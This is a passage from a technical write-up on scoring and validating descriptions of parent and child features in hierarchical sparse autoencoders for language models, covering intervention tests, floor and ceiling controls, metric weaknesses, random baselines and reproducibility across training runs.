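The interventions have to be equally strong for every feature, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat a few words, and such output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted $\alpha$ until each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount, measured as KL divergence. They used 30 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token on which the feature fired, and had the model generate up to eight more tokens.

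Their main result, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, was a slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores. Features whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were easier to describe. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it. Real features with their own labels also scored higher than random features or real features with shuffled labels. But the explainer wrote these labels from the interventions' effects, so these scores do not show that ordinary labels predict what a feature does.

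For a child, the relevant comparison is with the parent. In the H-SAE family described earlier, the parent responds to marriage and one child to divorce. Adding the parent's direction should produce more text about marriage in general, and adding the child's should produce more about divorce in particular. With $z$ as the child's label, and $i_c$ and $i_p$ as texts written with the child's and the parent's directions at equal strength, the score becomes

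$$S_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i_c) - \log p(z \mid i_p)\big]$$

This version is an untested proposal. In an H-SAE, the first text should come from adding both the parent's and the child's directions, because the child's direction does not include the parent's component.

The test does not suit labels that describe only the preceding text. For example, "comes directly after don't or won't" describes what precedes "stop" and implies nothing about what follows. Adding the child's direction to "The rain will stop" cannot change the words before "stop", so a low score would not be evidence against the label.

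Even a successful intervention shows only what the child's direction can do, which may differ from what it does when the model runs normally. The same survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

### Descriptions based on output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's inputs with labels written from its effects. They found the effects using two methods that require little compute. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from each list.

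To test a description against the output, they had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, and did the same for each of two random features. A judge read the description and the three sets of texts and chose the set that best matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Descriptions written from activating text usually did better on the input test, while those written from a feature's effects did better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with ordinary descriptions and 56.5% with descriptions from the first output method. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

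If the output test uses random features as the alternatives, a parent's label could pass the test for its child. To test what distinguishes the child, a labeller can use texts from the child, the parent and one sibling, and give the judge only the description of how the child narrows its parent.

The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The output description was broader than the input description for 23%, and the two had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. Broader output descriptions are a problem for child features, because a description of a child's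 effects may sound like its parent's label even when the child's inputs are clearly narrower.

### Children that differ only in effect

A child and its parent sometimes have clearly different effects even when no description of their inputs separates them. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern in the preceding tokens. The tokens it promotes most are forms of "she" and "her". If such a feature had a parent that promoted all personal pronouns, the useful differential label would be "makes female pronouns more likely", even though the passages that activate the child might look just like those that activate only the parent.

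The child fires on only some of the passages that activate the parent, so the passages must still differ in some way. The difference may lie in what the model is about to write, which depends on all the preceding text. Detection is then the wrong test, because a female pronoun may not appear in most of the passages the child fires on. The scorer should instead read each passage up to the marked token and judge whether a female pronoun is likely to come next.

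A label that describes a child feature's effect on the model's output should be a last resort, because almost any direction will promote some list of tokens. It is reasonable if several input labels have failed on new contexts and the judge can tell the child's texts from the parent's and a sibling's on prompts not used to write the label. The wording should make clear that the label describes an effect, so that no one uses it to search for activating text. If the child's effects also match the parent's, the child should keep its ordinary label.

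## Controls that show what the score is worth

A balanced accuracy of 0.80 in detection within the parent is poor if any careful reader could sort the child's contexts from the parent-only ones almost perfectly, and excellent if the best possible reader would get 0.81. A labeller can find out which by rerunning the test with the label replaced. Descriptions that should be useless give a floor, and example contexts give a ceiling. No one appears to have published either control for differential labels, but both adapt tests that researchers have run on single features or pairs.

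### The floor

To find the score's floor, the labeller changes only the description and keeps the scorer, contexts and prompt the same. The table lists invented scores for four replacement descriptions of the "stop" child, whose own label scored 0.96 in the earlier test, which was also invented.

| Description | Example | Score | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's label | The word stop | 0.50 | The parent's label already contains the difference |
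| A sibling's label | The word stop, as a command | 0.47 | The siblings' labels describe the same thing |
| A shuffled label | The word stop, in a recipe | 0.50 | Any specific description would do |
| A token list | stop, won't, don't, now | 0.93 | A list of words would do |

The parent's label can score above 0.50 if it describes the parent badly. In the earlier buffer example, the parent's label "things that protect" would exclude "buff" and "Buffy" by itself, so less of the score would be due to the child's differential label.

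A sibling's label should score at or below 0.50, because it fits some parent-only contexts and few of the child's. If it scores about as high as the child's own label, both labels probably describe something that the siblings share and the parent's other contexts lack.

A shuffled label combines this parent's label with a difference written for a child in another family. It tests whether the scorer does well with any detailed description, perhaps because it accepts whichever contexts look typical. One shuffled label might fit by accident, so it is better to try about 20. With 100 contexts of each kind, the best of them should rarely score much above 0.57 by chance.

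The token list contains the most frequent words in the child's contexts, excluding very common ones such as "the". In the example, it does nearly as well as the label, which adds only that "don't" or "won't" must come directly before "stop". For a child that fires on "Lily" and a parent that fires on female words in general, the list would do as well as any sentence, and the labeller could use "Lily" as the label.

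### The ceiling

To estimate the ceiling, the scorer reads ten child contexts and ten parent-only contexts from the set used for writing the label. It then assigns test contexts, one at a time, to one of the two groups. The scorer has the same kind of evidence as the explainer but no description. The labeller should repeat this with several draws of examples, since an unlucky draw lowers the score.

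The closest published test is Anthropic's sort evaluation, described in August 2024. Claude 3 Haiku received the contexts that most strongly activated each of two features, along with a new context, and predicted which feature the new context was more likely to activate. Random guessing would be right half the time. Anthropic had noticed that SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts, and wanted to know whether a reader could tell their meanings apart.

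However, the version that Anthropic used to compare SAEs paired features at random. Two random features out of about 260,000 will almost always be unrelated, so we learn little about clusters from that version. Anthropic kept it because its results tracked the SAEs' training loss as the researchers varied the number of features and the amount of training. For a family, the two groups have to be contexts where the child fires and contexts where only the parent fires. Both groups should also include examples from the whole range of activations, as the explainer's prompt does.

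Intruder detection, from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also works without labels. The evaluator reads four contexts that activate a feature and one that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. On 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model, people were right 65% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

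These intruders activated other SAE features that were not necessarily related to the one under test, so topic alone could often be enough to identify them. In a version of the test for feature families, the intruder would be a context that activates the parent but not the child. The published scores are therefore no guide to the maximum score to expect within a parent.

The score depends heavily on the evaluator. The features that were easy for people were largely easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but people usually did better. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. A low ceiling from a weak scorer may therefore reflect the scorer's limits, so the labeller should repeat the test with a stronger model before attributing the low ceiling to the features. A small embedding model is a poor substitute for the scorer. Its results correlated with human ones at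 only 0.48, probably because they reflected the whole passage and depended little on the token where the feature fired.

### Activation strength and the ceiling

The same study divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, or deciles, from weakest to strongest. People were right 78% of the time on the strongest deciles, and accuracy could be up to 20% higher there than on the weakest. A ceiling averaged over all activations can therefore hide a clear difference among the strong ones. If a child's ceiling is 0.90 for its stronger half and 0.60 for its weaker half, the label should include a note that it describes the stronger activations.

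In another experiment, all five contexts activated the same feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If strength made no difference to what the contexts were about, Llama 3.1 70B should have been right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when four contexts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, but only 13% of the time when the strengths were reversed. Perhaps the four weak contexts had so little in common that one of them often looked like the intruder.

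The ceiling is harder to interpret for a child that fires mainly where its parent fires strongly, because the scorer may be sorting the contexts by strength alone. The labeller should measure the ceiling again on contexts balanced for the parent's activation, as described earlier. If it falls, say from 0.85 to 0.55, the child's contexts differ from the parent's other contexts mainly in how strongly the parent fires.

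### A worked case

In the earlier example of complaints and furious complaints, suppose the child's label, "the angrier complaints", scores 0.80. The parent's label scores 0.50, and example contexts score 0.86. The share of the attainable gain that the label captures is

$$\frac{\text{label} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.86 - 0.50} \approx 0.83$$

The label captures 83% of what the scorer could get from the examples. Rewriting it could raise the score by at most about 0.06, unless the new wording works better than the examples.

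The table compares this case with three others, all invented.

| Floor | Label | Ceiling | Share captured | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 83% | The label is nearly as useful as the examples |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 22% | There is a difference, but the wording misses it |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | Not meaningful | The scorer finds no difference to state |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 127% | The label is more useful than the examples |

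The last row is possible because the ceiling isn't a strict maximum. A scorer that reads examples has to work out the rule from them, and a strong explainer may already have done that better. In the third row, the formula would give 50%, but both scores are within sampling error of 0.50, so the ratio is meaningless.

Even a good ratio is imprecise with 100 contexts of each kind. The standard errors of the label's score and the ceiling are then about 0.03 and 0.02. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the 83% ratio would run from roughly 64% to 102%. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower because both tests use the same contexts. The labeller should report the three scores along with the ratio.

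When the ceiling is high and the label's score is low, the mistakes usually suggest how to fix the label. Kim and colleagues describe two kinds of explainer failure that would produce this result. In "missed syntax", the explanation leaves out a surface pattern, such as a prefix that all the words share. In "missed context", it leaves out a topic, domain or tone. Kim and colleagues also attribute two failures to the SAE: incoherent splitting and "noisy activation", in which a feature's contexts have no coherent pattern. Both should give a low ceiling within the parent.

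### Measures that miss a bad label

The measure itself can also be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests measures by damaging a correct label in two ways and checking whether its score falls. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the cases the label covers, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random wrong cases until the label covers twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A measure passes if the score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons.

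Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is the number of cases that both the label and the neuron pick out divided by the number that at least one of them picks out. Recall never detected the extra cases. Balanced accuracy detected missing cases for nearly every neuron but extra cases for only 54%, and AUROC did little better.

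The weakness appears when a concept is rare. Suppose a label correctly accepts a share $f$ of all contexts. If it then accepts as many wrong contexts as right ones, it wrongly accepts a share $f/(1-f)$ of the negatives, and its balanced accuracy falls by

$$\frac{f}{2(1-f)}$$

Removing half of the right cases always costs 0.25. The table shows how uneven these penalties can be.

| Contexts in the test | $f$ | Penalty for doubling | Penalty for halving |
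|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Within the parent, rare child | 5% | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| Within the parent, common child | 20% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Testing within the parent mostly solves the problem when the child is common. When the child is rare, a label that accepts twice as many contexts as it should scores only 0.026 lower, about the size of the sampling error. This is consistent with the paper's simulations, in which every measure except recall passed the extra labels test on concepts present in more than 10% of inputs.

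For a child that fires on less than about a tenth of its parent's contexts, the labeller should therefore also report F1, using the precision formula given earlier to calculate it. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 under either kind of damage. In the invented "stop" test, the negation label has a balanced accuracy of 0.96, but the label's F1 is only 0.75 if the child fires on 5% of the parent's contexts. At that rate the parent's label gets an F1 of 0.10, so the floor is no longer 0.50 and has to be recalculated.

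The choice of contexts can make even a good measure unreliable. Pearson correlation passed the extra labels test for almost every neuron when the contexts were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% of neurons when half the contexts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random. Bills and colleagues used the second kind of sample for their simulation scores, which helps explain why overly broad labels scored so well.

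### Good scores from random networks

A label can be accurate even though the language model never learned the distinction it describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights, which can't have learned anything from text. They labelled 100 features from each SAE with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels by fuzzing.

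The scores from the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Fuzzing therefore detects whether a feature responds consistently to text, but a random network can preserve that consistency too, because the same token always enters it as the same vector.

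Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference, which is a good reason to include the token list among the floor controls. If the token list scores as well as the label, the family may involve only the identity of nearby words.

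Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They labelled 200 features from each SAE for Gemma 2 2B and tested each label on 50 activating passages and 50 random non-activating ones. The labels scored 0.88 on average for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one.

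The restriction is looser than it may sound, because a direction can still change considerably at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the encoder was free to learn. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Still, a difference of 0.02 is very small for a measure meant to show whether an SAE has found real features.

An experiment on artificial data is more worrying for child features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly always the most frequent ones. Children are rarer than their parents, so they are more likely to be wrong. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike the features in a real family.

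Neither study tested labels within a parent. A random network might do much worse on that test, since the child has to separate contexts that may all contain the same token. But attention in a random transformer still mixes in information from earlier words, so a feature for "stop" after "won't" could conceivably appear in an untrained model. Testing this would require running the whole procedure on families from a randomised copy of the language model. Heap and colleagues recommend randomised baselines of this kind as a routine check.

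### Judges that read only the labels

Asking a language model whether the child's label sounds like a special case of the parent's takes much less work. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare methods for finding families. The paper's own method, AG-SAE, trains SAEs of four widths on Gemma 2 2B and lets each feature have no parent, one parent or several.

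Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a label for each feature from 15 activating contexts. The researchers froze these labels, and the same model then judged the relations without being shown which method had produced them. For a child with one parent, it read both labels and three activating texts for each feature, and decided whether the child's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. For a child with several parents, it read only the labels and decided whether the parents together covered the child's meaning and whether each parent was relevant.

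The researchers also ran a predictive test that used activations but no labels. A relation passed if the parents predicted the child's contribution to the SAE's output on new text better than any smaller or alternative set the researchers tried. The table gives the percentage of sampled relations that passed each test.

| Method | One parent: judge | One parent: predictive test | Several parents: judge | Several parents: predictive test |
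|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 76.9 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 97.0 |
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 69.1 | 71.5 | 58.3 | 32.6 |
| Luo and colleagues' joint training | 56.9 | 92.9 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Tree SAE | 23.3 | 24.6 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The judge rejected more than three quarters of the Tree SAE pairs, so it doesn't approve everything. The predictive test favours AG-SAE because it closely resembles the rule AG-SAE uses to choose parents. The judge's verdicts are less biased in this way, and AG-SAE leads on those too.

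The two tests can give very different results for separately trained SAEs. The judge approved 58.3% of their relations with several parents, but only 32.6% of the same relations passed the predictive test. So for at least a quarter of these relations, the labels fitted together well but the activations did not support the relation. A failure may only mean that one of the parents was unnecessary, but the judge had to check for that too, and the labels did not reveal it.

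A judge of this kind reads only the two labels, so it can't check whether either is correct. Suppose the explainer wrongly labels the "stop" child "the word stop, where it describes something annoying". The judge should approve this label because it is more specific than "the word stop". Any label that adds a restriction to the parent's label is more specific by construction, and the prompt proposed earlier always produces labels in this form. The judge's approval would therefore be no evidence that these labels are correct.

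A judge can also reject a genuine pair because its labels are bad. In AG-SAE, nearly all relations with one parent passed the predictive test, but the judge rejected 23% of them. Bad labels may explain some of those rejections.

Labels alone don't show whether a hierarchy meets several of the requirements that Grandien and colleagues list. The parent should fire whenever the child does, usually at least as strongly. The two should also grow stronger together. When they don't, the SAE may have a "soft" form of absorption, in which a stronger child gradually weakens its parent without switching it off. Both forms of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies they found in SAEs for images. For example, the labels "tennis" and "tennis racket" look like a valid parent and child even if the tennis feature weakens whenever a racket appears.

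Judges that read labels are still useful for finding duplicate labels, contradictions and bad grammar. Any other use requires measuring the judge's own floor, which is how often it approves a parent's label combined with a difference taken from another feature.

### Features with several parents

In AG-SAE, 24% of the features with a parent had more than one. That share depends on the method's thresholds, but features with multiple parents are common enough to need their own controls.

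Shen and colleagues examine a child feature that fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. It has three parents: one for appellate expressions in general, one for forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", including non-legal uses of "appeal", and one for terms for the parties in a lawsuit. In almost five million tokens, the child fired on 484, and all three parents fired on 442 of those. The three parents fired together on only six other tokens.

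Almost no contexts therefore activate all three parents but not the child. "Fires where all three parents fire" accurately describes the child, so the combination needs no differential label. The child still differs from each parent separately, since it fires on 11%, 38% and 5% of their respective activations.

When a child has several parents, the other parents' labels can serve as another control. Suppose one parent is for "appeal" and "appellant", and another is labelled "refers to a party in a lawsuit". To distinguish the child from the first parent, the labeller might write "refers to someone who is appealing a court decision". If the other parent's label scores as well as this new label on examples where the first parent is active, the new label has added nothing, and it is simpler to describe the child as the overlap between its parents. No one appears to have tried this.

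The judge's verdicts are especially hard to interpret when a child has several parents. The judge approved 71% of AG-SAE's relations with two parents and 79% of those with three, although the relations with three did slightly worse on the predictive test. The approval rate may have been higher with three parents because three labels cover more meanings than two, which makes it easier for a child's label to seem to fit.

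### When to record "no statable difference"

The decision should rest mainly on the ceiling, since a low label score may only mean bad wording. The labeller can create fake children by pooling a family's child and parent-only contexts and splitting them at random into two groups. Measuring the ceiling for many such splits gives an estimate of how high it gets by chance. If 20 fake children have ceilings between 0.44 and 0.57 and the real child's is 0.55, the result is no evidence of a difference between the real child's contexts and the parent-only ones. Running the explainer on the same fake children also shows how often it produces a label when the correct output is NONE.

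If the ceiling falls within the fake range, the labeller can record "no statable difference", but only after trying a stronger scorer, longer excerpts and several explainer attempts. The record should include the ceiling and the name of the scorer, because a later model may find a difference. The record applies only to the features' contexts, and two features with similar contexts can still do different things.

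In May 2026, Anthropic gave the example of two features in one of its models that both fired on "green" in the question "What is the color of grass?" They fired most strongly in similar contexts, and both promoted words related to green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

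Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 with example contexts alone. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score only slightly, to 0.446. Adding the later features that each feature influences instead improved it to 0.381. With only ten groups, these figures are rough, but they suggest that contexts are little help in identifying which of several similar features matters. Before recording that a child has no statable difference from its parent, a labeller should therefore compare their effects, as described in the previous section.

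Retraining an SAE with different random starting weights can show whether the same features recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched each feature with a partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

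Wider SAEs overlapped less between runs, and the rarest features often appeared in only one run. Both findings suggest that child features may not reappear in another run, since they tend to be rare features of wide SAEs. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

To apply this to a family, the labeller would search a second SAE for a feature that picks out the same part of the parent's contexts. The search should use half of the contexts and the final comparison the other half, as when choosing among many candidate labels. The table shows a proposed way to combine the result with the ceiling.

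| Ceiling | Same split in another run? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Write a differential label |
| High | No | Write a label, and note that the split may be specific to this SAE |
| At chance | Yes | Keep looking, especially at longer contexts and effects |
| At chance | No | Record "no statable difference" |

The third row deserves the most effort. Two training runs are unlikely to make the same arbitrary split, so a split that appears in both probably has a cause in the model's activations, even if the scorer can't identify it.

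In the second row, the label may be accurate. Paulo and Belrose found features that appeared in only one of two runs and still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The feature matched to it in the other run was almost unrelated. A split can therefore have a good label and still depend on the random starting weights.

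Failing to find the split in one other run is weak evidence against it, since most features in the Llama SAEs would fail that test. More runs help only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If more training isn't feasible, the labeller should decide using the ceiling and the comparison of effects, and record that no one has checked whether the split appears in another run.
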